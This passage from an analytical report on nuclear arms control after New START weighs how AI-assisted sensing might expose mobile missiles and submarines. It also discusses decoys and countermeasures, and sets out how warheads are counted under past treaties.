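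The pattern of offers and refusals also fits the political explanation fairly well. Russia, which relies heavily on mobile missiles, offered to keep the caps. The United States, whose submarines are probably the hardest nuclear forces to find, let the offer lapse. If fear of AI tracking were the main obstacle, the countries that rely most on mobile missiles should be the most reluctant to accept limits.

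Russia's offer is weaker evidence than it appears, however. It would have lasted only a year, too short to build many new launchers anyway, and would not have required Russia to disclose anything. A government worried about AI could have made the same offer with little risk. The AI argument is mainly about longer treaties that require countries to share data, and Russia has not had to decide on one since New START expired.

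China's position is harder to classify because its political and technical reasons can overlap. It was refusing three-way talks by 2020, and its complaint about unequal arsenals is enough to explain the refusal. But a Chinese planner who worries about having too few missiles may be thinking partly about how many an opponent could find.

### Whether limits still serve the United States

Some US analysts would oppose a return to New START's limits even if Russia offered full inspections. They include writers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the Heritage Foundation and the National Institute for Public Policy, three US organisations with hawkish views on nuclear policy. They argue that the United States must now deter two large nuclear rivals with a force that negotiators sized mainly to deter one.

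The argument depends on US planners aiming at an opponent's military forces, including its nuclear forces. More Chinese silos therefore mean more targets. China has built about 320 new silos in its northern deserts. If the United States assigned two warheads to each, as in the earlier example, it would need 640, or 41% of New START's limit of 1,550. Those warheads would no longer be available for targets in Russia.

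The United States could also face wars with Russia and China at once, or one soon after the other. If it used much of its arsenal against Russia, China might see an opportunity in Asia, and the reverse could also happen. Supporters of a larger force therefore want enough weapons in reserve to deter the second country after a war with the first. In 2023, a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress made a similar case and recommended preparing to deploy some or all of the country's stored warheads.

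From this point of view, a two-country treaty looks like a poor bargain because it would restrict the United States in its competition with both rivals while restricting only one of them.

The Arms Control Association replies that the existing US force is already "more than sufficient" to deter all adversaries, and that much of it is nearly invulnerable. It expects Russia and China to respond to a US build-up with measures of their own. On that view, the United States could spend heavily and end up facing more weapons.

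This reply relies mainly on submarines. A US ballistic missile submarine has 20 usable launch tubes and four or five warheads per missile, so it carries about 80 to 100 warheads. Six at sea would carry 480 to 600. If the aim is to threaten unacceptable damage in retaliation, that number could deter Russia and China together and would not have to grow each time China builds a silo, because the same surviving submarine can threaten either country. It is clearly too small to destroy most of both countries' nuclear forces.

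The two camps therefore disagree mainly about what nuclear weapons are for. Supporters of a larger force doubt that an opponent would believe a threat to destroy its cities, while their critics doubt that the United States could afford a build-up big enough to disarm two large opponents.

The case for a build-up also has a practical weakness, because without limits Russia can expand too. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could nearly double its deployed arsenal. Gottemoeller told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2026 that Russia could quickly move ahead in uploading warheads if the United States rejected Putin's offer and began its own expansion. With a cap on Russia, the United States would not have to respond to Russian growth as well as China's. Someone worried about both rivals could therefore reasonably favour keeping Russia limited for a few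 years, provided the United States could leave the agreement if China's arsenal grew too large.

None of this reasoning depends on AI, and it may be enough to keep the United States from accepting the old limits. But both sides make assumptions about how many weapons would survive an attack. The Arms Control Association's confidence in a modest force depends largely on submarines staying hidden. If AI eventually made them easier to find, the case for a larger or more varied force would be stronger.

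### What officials leave unsaid about AI

In the press accounts of these exchanges, no US, Russian or Chinese official gave AI as a reason to refuse limits. DiNanno's stated priorities concerned Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons. Shen spoke about the size of China's arsenal, and Peskov about Britain and France. Trump said at Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, but he did not present them as a condition for a nuclear agreement.

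The day after the summit, Ryabkov came closest to raising AI when he said it would be rash to reduce security and stability to nuclear weapons alone, given the appearance of new kinds of weapons, according to Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026). He did not mention AI in the reported remarks, and he could have meant many other things, such as accurate conventional missiles or weapons in space.

Governments have good reasons to keep quiet about AI even if it worries them. A country that announced its mobile launchers were becoming easy to find would encourage its opponents to keep looking. It might also reveal what its spies had learned about the opponents' software. Diplomats may not know the details, since military staffs do most force planning in secret. Public documents reveal little. The US National Defense Strategy of January 2026 covered nuclear forces only briefly, promising to "modernize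 and adapt" them.

Still, secrecy cannot fully explain Russia's silence about AI. Russia has complained about US missile defence for decades, even though complaining amounts to admitting that its retaliation might fail. It could complain about AI tracking in the same general terms without revealing which launchers were at risk. It has apparently not done so in these exchanges, which suggests that AI ranks below missile defence among its reasons for refusing talks, or at least that Russian diplomats see less to gain from raising it.

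AI could also affect the talks by helping to cause the objections that officials do raise. Suppose China is building more missiles partly because it expects US sensors and software to find more of the ones it has. The United States responds by deciding it can no longer accept New START's limits. US officials would cite China's build-up, and Chinese officials would reply that their arsenal was still smaller. Both would be telling the truth, but neither would mention AI, which had helped cause the deadlock.

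There is no public evidence that AI played this part in China's build-up. China had other reasons to expand, including US missile defences, accurate conventional weapons and a wish for major-power status. It also began building its large silo fields around 2020, before most of the recent advances in AI. Satellites can already locate fixed silos, so building more of them would be an odd answer to better tracking alone. The silos make more sense as a way to present an attacker with too many targets, one of the responses to lost concealment that Lieber and Press describe.

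## Whether AI can find mobile missiles and submarines

To destroy a nuclear weapon before its owner can fire it, an attacker has to find it, track it and get a warhead close to it before it moves. AI can speed up finding and tracking if sensors have collected useful data, but it does not put a satellite overhead, make sound carry further through seawater or shorten a missile's flight. How much AI threatens a nuclear force therefore depends on what protects that force now, which differs between silos, mobile launchers and submarines.

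### Silos

Satellites can already locate missile silos without AI. A country can leave some silos empty without revealing which, but an opponent with enough warheads can target all of them.

A silo's protection comes from its thick concrete and from how quickly its missile can be launched. The concrete gives much less protection than it did in the 1980s, as Lieber and Press's figures on accuracy showed. Glickman, in *Missile Defense of the ICBM Leg*, argues that US silos are becoming more vulnerable too, because Russia and China have probably made their missiles more accurate and are fitting them with multiple warheads. He recommends missile defences around the silo fields. AI may help engineers improve accuracy further, but most of the gains so far came without it.

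Warning time still protects missiles in silos. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which may give the defender time to detect the attack and launch its own missiles before they are hit. Pimpale notes in a 2026 article that a submarine could fire a missile on a flatter path than usual and hit a target 2,000 kilometres away in ten minutes, which would leave very little time for a decision. But the attacker would have to bring its submarines close to a defended coast, and silos far inland might still be out of range.

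Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could carry small warheads that cause little or no fallout. A disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the taboo against starting one. This seems too optimistic for an attack on a whole arsenal. Small warheads work only if the attacker knows exactly where each target is, which it rarely does for mobile launchers.

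### Mobile launchers between sightings

An attacker that knows where a mobile launcher is can easily destroy it, but that knowledge soon goes out of date. If a launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, the area it could be in grows with the square of the time since the last sighting.

| Time since last sighting | Distance travelled | Possible area | Warheads needed to cover it |
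|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3.3 km | 35 km² | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | about 25 |
| 2 hours | 80 km | 20,000 km² | about 400 |

The last column assumes that one warhead destroys any launcher within an area of 50 square kilometres. This round number was chosen to fit the RAND model that Geist and Lohn described, in which an attacker needs three warheads after ten minutes. Roads and terrain reduce the area a launcher can reach, often by a lot. If the launcher could reach only a fifth of the ground within 20 kilometres, five warheads would be enough instead of 25.

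A mobile launcher can also move while the attacker's missile is in flight. An intercontinental missile takes half an hour to arrive, so even an attacker that knows a launcher's exact location at the moment of firing needs about 25 warheads for that one launcher if its crew has started to drive. A missile from a nearby submarine arrives in ten minutes, which reduces the number to three. To do much better, the attacker has to keep tracking the launcher during the flight and redirect its warheads, or guess where the launcher is going.

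AI could help with the guessing, and even more with the backlog of data that analysts have no time to study. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed both uses in an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, after writing about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*. Winter-Levy said pictures for training software are easy to get because China parades its launchers through Beijing. Good software might shrink the area to search, and therefore to attack, by orders of magnitude.

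However, software can find a launcher only if a sensor has captured an image of it. Ordinary camera satellites cannot see at night or through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes, can do both, but a radar satellite in low orbit stays over an area for only minutes. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the claim that an attacker could track launchers in real time depends on satellites passing every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft helping to fill the gaps. In 24 minutes a launcher can drive 16 kilometres, so it could be anywhere within an area of 800 square kilometres. Aircraft could watch it between passes, but over Russia or China they would have to survive the air defences.

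Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher crew can drive while none is overhead and hide before the next one arrives. This tactic is central to the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021), an unsigned research proposal with tentative findings. It describes the attacker's knowledge as probabilities spread over the map. A pass that finds nothing on a road rules out some locations, but the probabilities spread again during the next gap in coverage. After a few gaps the attacker has lost the launcher, and it stays lost for as long as it can hide. The proposal also criticises Lieber and Press for relying on a constellation of 21 radar satellites, which it says would leave significant gaps.

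Radar has other limits. Its wide-area mode detects only moving vehicles, so it loses a launcher that stops. Another mode has a narrow field of view. Some launchers will always be hidden when leaders decide whether to strike, so an attacker would need to track them all for days or weeks beforehand, switching between modes without losing any.

### The price of continuous tracking

In his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald found that an attacker would need 50 or more radar satellites to track mobile missile launchers, depending on the conditions, at a cost of a few hundred billion dollars. He simulated how often several satellite constellations would detect moving launchers and modelled how the attacker's uncertainty about their locations grew between detections. He then calculated how many warheads it would take to cover the areas where the launchers could be, for one opponent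 about as strong as the attacker and one weaker.

MacDonald also found that the defender could defeat such a system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. The Stanton proposal lists jammers and simple physical decoys as examples, but it resembles MacDonald's work so closely that it probably should not count as independent support. In a later talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that other scholars had implicitly assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. He concluded that mobile missiles can easily survive today if their crews make simple changes in how they operate.

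That conclusion depends on crews making the changes. To move only during gaps in satellite coverage, they need discipline, enough places to hide and good information about the satellites. Cheaper satellites may also have reduced the price since 2021. The United States is working on its own radar constellation and plans to launch the first satellite in 2028, according to Pimpale.

AI would make the most difference after such a constellation was complete. Even perfect image analysis can't keep track of launchers if there are long gaps between satellite passes. Once coverage is continuous, human analysts could not keep up with the work of following thousands of vehicles at once and telling launchers from lorries. A government that sees an opponent launching dozens of radar satellites therefore has reason to worry about the opponent's software as well.

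### Listening for submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar detects noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. It does not reveal the listener's position, but it shows only the direction of a sound. The listener has to manoeuvre or combine the data with another sensor's to work out the distance.

Active sonar sends out a powerful pulse and detects the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes almost no noise. However, the echo has to travel back to the searcher, so the submarine can usually detect the sonar from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, and can then avoid it.

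Modern missile submarines are so quiet that passive sonar often works only at short range. In 2009 two of them, the British HMS *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic. Commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier, which helps submarines hide. Climate change may help too, because temperature affects how sound travels through water. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) modelled the effect of warming and found that detection ranges would shrink in most of the areas it studied.

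AI could help sonar operators pick out the faint sound of a submarine from background noise. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that this is hard because searching a large area involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a target. If a system makes a million decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in every 100,000, it produces ten false alarms an hour, or 240 a day. Making the software less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more submarines. A better algorithm eases this trade-off but does not remove it.

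False alarms also make tracking harder. Software has to join separate detections into a path, and if too many are false, it will produce plausible paths for submarines that do not exist. Stefanick notes that beyond a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power. That threshold depends on the sensors and the surroundings, so an attacker would have to improve its sensors as well as its software.

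Search takes a long time even without false alarms. If the target moves at random, it may enter an area that the searcher has just left. A standard model gives the chance of finding it after time *t* as 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. The chance reaches 95% after about three sweeps and 99% after about 4.6, but never reaches 100%.

Detection range matters because it determines how long a sweep takes. A searcher that moved at 20 kilometres an hour and detected any submarine within 10 kilometres would cover 400 square kilometres an hour, so it would need more than 11 years to sweep 40 million square kilometres of ocean. A hundred such searchers would need about four months for a 95% chance of finding one particular submarine. If the detection range fell to 1 kilometre, they would need more than three years. Software that increased the range by half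 would cut the search time by a third, which would be useful but would still leave submarines hard to find.

After finding one submarine, the attacker has to follow it while searching for the rest. In the Cold War, US submarines could trail Soviet ones because they were much quieter and could risk manoeuvring at higher speed. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

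### The view from space and underwater drones

Pimpale's plan for finding submarines relies less on sound. A moving submarine can leave a faint pattern on the surface, which radar satellites can detect in some conditions. Pimpale would add satellites with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. He says that lidar at certain frequencies could detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Since satellites would detect each submarine only occasionally, underwater drones would have to follow it between sightings.

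Stefanick and Sanchez disagree with Pimpale about the sensors. Stefanick accepts that radar can sometimes detect surface traces, but finds no evidence that it can reliably find and follow missile submarines moving slowly at great depth. In an MIT talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (an SSBN is a nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine), Sanchez made order-of-magnitude estimates for several methods. Space-based sensors and lidar would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Quantum sensors, which can measure very small magnetic changes, would not address current technical limitations. The magnetic disturbance from a steel hull is detectable only nearby, so a searcher must already know roughly where to look.

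Drones avoid some of these problems because they can get close. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* advises the US military to assume that drones will eventually be able to track its missile submarines, though they will need better propulsion, energy storage and sonar first. Stefanick doubts that, within the next decade or two, drones will have the endurance and speed to trail submarines secretly. Drones would also often have to work in groups, and their messages to each other could reveal their location.

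AI can help a drone steer itself and interpret the sounds it detects. It has less effect on how much energy a small hull can store, although AI-assisted research might eventually produce better batteries. Pimpale's forecast depends partly on such indirect gains.

### Open oceans and protected seas

US missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, so an opponent would struggle even to begin a search. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and have to pass close to US allies to reach the open ocean. The main route from China's northern waters into the Pacific, the Miyako Strait, is about 250 kilometres wide, and Chinese researchers believe the United States and Japan keep sonar there. Russia and China therefore hold many of their submarines in "bastions", areas near home that they protect with aircraft, ships, mines and underwater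 sensors.

While an attacking submarine searches a bastion for a missile submarine, the defender is also searching for the attacker. Suppose the attacker would take 30 days on average to find a missile submarine, and the defender's sensors would take ten to find the attacker. In the simplest model, the defender then has a 75% chance of making the first detection. Even if the attacker finds its target and begins to trail it, the missile submarine can occasionally pass over friendly sensors so that they can detect any submarine following it.

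New sensors and AI could make bastions safer, because a navy can install and repair equipment more easily near home than off an enemy's coast. Stefanick therefore expects their protection to improve faster than the threat to them. The United States also has fewer submarines to send into bastions. It had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in its whole fleet in 2022.

How well China's submarines can hide is less clear. Stefanick cites a 2009 US naval intelligence assessment that rated China's Jin-class missile submarines as noisier than Russia's Akula-class attack submarines. Later models are probably quieter, and a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not be highly certain of finding China's missile submarines in a crisis. China would still take a larger risk than the United States under a treaty that left China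 dependent on a few submarines.

### Forecasts of transparent oceans

Some researchers expect that within a few decades submarines will no longer be able to hide. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a study from the Australian National University, predicted that detection would be "very likely" by the 2050s and that countermeasures would only reduce this to "likely". The study's team included experts from several fields, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will Science and Technology Make the Oceans Transparent?* (2020), but its model relied on subjective judgements of probability. In a 2025 article for City St George's, a university in London, the engineer David Stupples wrote that submarines could lose the ability to hide as early as the 2030s.

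Chinese articles have claimed that a network of sensors could reduce the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, pointed out that this would need many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each type of submarine sounds, Asia Times reported. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that NASA had once seen everything down to the seabed by layering sensors over a small area about 25 miles off the coast, but that nobody could do the same across an entire ocean.

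The most recent detailed assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), is sceptical. Sanchez examined the technologies in this debate and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar signals could improve detection. Sanchez called the gains evolutionary and thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. Stefanick likewise expects these submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond.

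Sanchez and Stefanick give the better reasons, because they examine how the sensors work and what would limit them. They are probably right about present capabilities and the next several years, but their conclusions are less certain for the 2040s. They rely on public information, and the United States became better at tracking Soviet submarines than most outsiders knew at the time. They also start from known types of sensor, so they can say little about methods that AI researchers might discover.

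### A large lead in AI

Pimpale argues that a disarming strike is physically possible but has always been too expensive. The attacker would have to prevent a launch on warning, destroy the silos, find the submarines and mobile launchers, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the nuclear taboo. Pimpale also argues that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead could then build satellites, drones and interceptors all at once, while its opponents still paid the old prices.

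The argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defence loses the competition, but it wins if AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same. A country that fell behind could not recover by building more missiles, because each one would cost more to build than the leader would pay to stop it.

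Pimpale cites the accounts of two US rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence that costs could fall so far. Research and development takes up 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21–22%. Most of that is office work, which AI could plausibly take over. The remaining 31–51% covers production, including technicians, materials and parts. If AI eliminated all costs except production, total costs would fall by a factor of about two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70–80%.

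Some of that is possible, since the price of parts includes office work. Pimpale mentions star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. These can sell for more than $100,000, although their components may cost only a few thousand. But in a programme with thousands of identical satellites or interceptors, research adds little to the cost of each one, so physical work makes up a larger share. A tenfold cost reduction by the mid-2030s therefore looks to be at the optimistic end of the range unless AI also transforms manufacturing.

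Missile defence is a good test because the attacker in Pimpale's scenario needs it to stop any missiles that survive the first strike. Interceptors in low orbit keep circling the Earth, so only a small fraction are near enough to stop a missile at any moment. If one in 20 is in range, a country needs 2,000 in orbit to have 100 available. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the US think tank FPRI, estimated that a US system would need thousands to tens of thousands of interceptors and that opponents could easily counter it. Pimpale also expects such a system to need tens of thousands, but thinks AI could make them affordable.

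Opponents could respond with decoys that are cheaper than interceptors, or with weapons that avoid missile defences, such as Russia's Poseidon drone, formerly called Status-6. Winter-Levy put the cost of a system that might stop North Korea's missiles at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Even at a tenth of that price, the system would cost $350 billion and would not be designed to stop Russia's arsenal.

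Cheaper hardware would help more with finding mobile launchers than with finding submarines. A tenfold drop in cost would bring MacDonald's radar constellation down to a few tens of billions of dollars, which the United States or China could easily afford. But he also found that cheap countermeasures could defeat the constellation, and that would still be true. If Sanchez is right, the limits on finding submarines are mainly physical, so more satellites that cannot detect objects deep underwater would not help much, however little they cost.

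The AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner goes further, claiming that superintelligent AI could locate an opponent's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think he could be right but doubt it, because nuclear weapons use fairly old technology and are not connected to networks that an AI could simply hack. Churning seawater also limits how much information even a perfect acoustic sensor can receive.

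### AI that helps forces hide

The defender can also use AI to hide its weapons. Edward Geist, the RAND researcher who wrote the earlier study with Lohn, develops this argument in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Lalwani summarised it for 80,000 Hours, AI could help militaries plan deception well enough to offset apparent advances in surveillance. A defender could use it to choose when launchers move, coordinate decoys, or test camouflage against software like the enemy's. An attacker might then receive much more data and still misjudge where the weapons are.

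Geist also argues that some of these search problems may be computationally intractable, meaning the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that even extremely advanced AI could not finish it. Winter-Levy was not sure he would go that far. His caution seems right, since an approximate answer could often be enough for an attacker. Stefanick's point about false alarms is narrower but easier to defend, because more computing cannot supply information that the sensors never collected.

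Decoys can greatly increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. In the earlier RAND-based example, an attacker needed 180 warheads for 60 mobile launchers. If the defender added four convincing decoys for each launcher, the attacker would have to target 300 vehicles with 900 warheads, or 58% of New START's limit. The decoys have to move, emit heat and reflect radar much like real launchers, or software will learn to ignore them. To create a decoy at sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

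Many other countermeasures are simple. Crews can cover stretches of road with netting, hide in tunnels or drive faster, and in a war their government could shoot at the satellites. Recent wars suggest that old methods of deception still work against modern sensors. Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the US military, reported that Ukrainian air defence units had used decoys to deceive Russian forces and that similar decoys could protect expensive US systems. Lieber himself told Inside Science that North Korea would find countermeasures to any technology the United States developed.

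The experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed saw new ways for AI and large datasets to expose nuclear forces, particularly through attacks on the people responsible for them. These people may be harder to hide than vehicles, since a soldier's phone could reveal a launcher that no satellite had found. The experts also saw ways for new technology to make deterrence more resilient.

On present evidence, Russia and China could accept a cap without making their mobile missiles easy to find, as long as the cap allowed countermeasures against detection.

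### How sure an attacker would have to be

A simple calculation supports Press's case for a varied nuclear force. If an attacker had a 95% chance of completely destroying each of the silo, mobile launcher and submarine forces, and these chances were independent, it would have an 86% chance of destroying all three. That leaves a one-in-seven chance of retaliation, possibly by a submarine with dozens of warheads.

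A government could rehearse parts of such an operation but could not test the whole in advance, because a realistic trial against an opponent's submarines or command systems might look like the start of a war. Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, then risk the country's cities on that belief. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that few leaders would take that risk, and that deterrence will therefore probably survive.

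Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* sets a slightly lower standard. The attacker has to destroy enough of the opponent's weapons, almost all of them, that retaliation would not cause "unacceptable" damage. People disagree about how much damage is unacceptable. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Russian and Chinese planners know that, under this policy, AI that found many of an opponent's launchers would be valuable even if it missed some.

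The speed of change matters as well as its size. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI produces a military advantage with how fast opponents adapt. If AI improved from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, an opponent might be exposed until it could respond. But armed forces would still need to test the new systems, train people and build hardware. Large projects such as Pimpale's would be visible for years, which would give opponents time to hide their forces better or build more of them.

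A sudden improvement in software, which opponents might not notice, would still depend on existing sensors. These leave gaps in the coverage of mobile launchers, and the ones used to find submarines are mostly short-range sonar. Opponents who feared such an improvement might disperse their launchers, drive them faster, communicate with them less or let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire. Winter-Levy warns that these steps could preserve deterrence while making accidents more likely.

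## What a new agreement would have to count

Two governments that agree to limit their nuclear weapons can still disagree about how many they have. A missile that has room for eight warheads but holds four could count as one, four or eight. A B-52 bomber can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles but normally carries none, so it could count as anything from zero to 20. The parties first need a counting rule that assigns an agreed number of warheads to each delivery system, regardless of what it actually carries. Better inspections would not settle which number to use, because inspectors can report only what they see. AI adds a further problem because some of the advantages it offers cannot be counted in units.

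### How New START counted warheads

START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. Russia declared ten for the SS-18, a large silo-based missile, so every SS-18 counted as ten. Article III of New START instead counted the warheads each missile actually carried, but counted every bomber as one warhead regardless of its load.

The missile rule gave a country credit for removing warheads, but someone had to inspect the missile to confirm the number. The bomber rule was a deliberate simplification. The United States argued in 2010 that bombers posed no first-strike threat and that few or none routinely carried nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox 2026), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group.

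The bomber rule is the main reason published estimates of the two arsenals exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,718. The federation counts weapons stored at bomber bases as deployed, because crews could load them quickly, and it also counts US tactical bombs in Europe. The table converts the US estimate to New START's rules. Its breakdown comes from *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), which gives the same US total a year later. The number of bombers comes from Knox.

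| US weapons | Federation's estimate | Under New START's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 970 |
| Bombers | 300 weapons at their bases | 43 aircraft |
| Tactical bombs in Europe | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,770 | 1,413 |

The result is within six of the 1,419 warheads that the United States reported in May 2023 as its total for 1 March.

The Russian figures do not convert as neatly. The 2025 estimate had 1,518 warheads on missiles and 200 weapons at bomber bases. Replacing the 200 with Russia's roughly 60 bombers gives about 1,578, still slightly over the limit. The March 2026 estimate, in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), was 1,596 for missiles alone. Adding the 60 bombers makes about 1,656, or 7% over the limit. Kristensen and colleagues nevertheless think Russia appears to have stayed within the limits.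 Their estimate cannot settle whether it did, because Russia has released no figures since September 2022 and outsiders have to guess how many warheads each missile holds.

### Warheads in storage

New START's warhead limit did not cover stored weapons. The next table shows how many warheads each country has deployed on strategic forces and how many more it could upload from storage. The US estimates are Knox's. The Russian ones come from the 2026 estimates by Kristensen and colleagues, and the upload figures are the warheads available for each type of weapon minus those already deployed.

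| | US deployed | US could add | Russia deployed | Russia could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 400 | 892 | 200 |
| Submarine missiles | 970 | 950 | 704 | 224 |
| Bombers | 300 | 480 | 200 | 386 |
| Total | 1,670 | 1,830 | 1,796 | 810 |

Both countries could arm their bombers within days or weeks. Loading the submarines would take months, and loading the land-based missiles would take several years. For the US submarines, the Federation of American Scientists considers 400 to 500 extra warheads more realistic than a full load.

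On these numbers, Russia could increase its deployed force by 45%. Kristensen and colleagues also repeat an older estimate of up to 60%, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote in February that both arsenals could nearly double. The 45% figure fits the latest stockpile estimate best. But it assumes that Russia builds no new warheads, and Knox reports that some analysts think Russia has a hidden potential of thousands more. Russia is thought to have a large warhead industry, while the United States cannot meet its goal of making 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030.

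A cap on deployed warheads leaves the United States with the larger reserve for a quick expansion of its arsenal, though Russia may have the advantage in a long one. New START addressed this problem only indirectly, by limiting launchers.

China hardly fits these categories. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter by Kristensen and Korda (2026) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that China has about 620 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the US military stockpile and 4,400 in Russia's. According to the chapter, China may have deployed no more than 34 of its warheads. It stores most of the rest apart from its missiles, so New START's missile rule would give it a count in the dozens. By that count China would be far behind Russia and the United States, but it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country.

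### Shorter-range and dual-capable weapons

Russia also has nuclear weapons that New START left out, for shorter-range missiles, aircraft, ships and air defences. US intelligence puts the number at 1,000 to 2,000, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate 1,794. The United States has about 200 such weapons.

Experts disagree about whether Russia's non-strategic nuclear arsenal is growing or shrinking. *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that it has grown by 25% since 2010. Kristensen and colleagues think it has shrunk from nearly 2,000 warheads over about the same period. The U.S. State Department told Congress in March 2026 that there were no signs yet of a large-scale increase, which makes the claim of growth harder to accept. A treaty needs an agreed starting number, but the US estimate spans a range larger than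 China's whole arsenal.

The usual solution, counting launchers instead of warheads, works badly here because nearly all of Russia's shorter-range systems can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia has fired conventional versions of several of them at Ukraine, including the Iskander, Kinzhal and newer Oreshnik missiles. If every such launcher counted as nuclear, the total would be far too high, and a cap would restrict Russia's conventional war as well as its nuclear forces. If none counted, Russia could keep a large nuclear force outside the treaty.

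The same problem would arise with China, which is fielding dual-capable missiles for use in its own region. *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, a paper by Kroenig and Rosenstein for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warns that these missiles could make a regional crisis harder for the United States to manage. Counting warheads would avoid the ambiguity, but only if each country allowed some way of confirming what is in its storage bunkers.

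### Burevestnik and Poseidon

Russia is developing two intercontinental weapons that are neither ballistic missiles nor bombers. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia says flew 14,000 kilometres in a test in October 2025. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to attack coastal cities. Neither was thought to be operational in early 2026.

New START let either party raise a "new kind" of strategic weapon in the treaty's commission but set no rule for counting one. *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START*, published by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, reports Lavrov as saying that the new Sarmat missile and Avangard glide vehicle fit the old definitions but Poseidon and Burevestnik do not. A Russian official suggested separate agreements for Poseidon and Burevestnik. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general, said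 that if the United States wanted to include Poseidon, he would ask for the American orbital drone to be included in return.

Researchers have identified one probable Burevestnik site, with nine launch pads. Russia plans three or perhaps four submarines for Poseidon, and the first two can reportedly carry up to six Poseidons each. Together, that would be only about 30 weapons, or 2% of New START's warhead limit. They add little to Russia's ability to destroy the United States, because its ordinary missiles can already do that. Russia built them to get past missile defences, so its willingness to limit them will probably depend on what happens to those defences.

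### Equal arsenals with unequal chances of survival

Even a treaty that counted every warhead correctly could leave one country much weaker. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles. A has better tracking and precise conventional missiles, and could destroy 80% of B's force in a first strike. B could destroy only 40% of A's. After a first strike by the other country, B would have 200 warheads left, while A would have 600. If A also had interceptors able to stop 100 warheads, B could deliver only 100 of its remaining 200.

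Those interceptors would stop a tenth of B's full force but half of what survived a first strike, so tracking, conventional missiles and missile defence are more threatening together than separately. To deliver 600 warheads after an attack, as A could, B would need 3,500 missiles, which a treaty with equal limits would forbid. Better AI could widen the gap by raising the 80% or by making the interceptors more accurate, and both countries would still declare 1,000 warheads.

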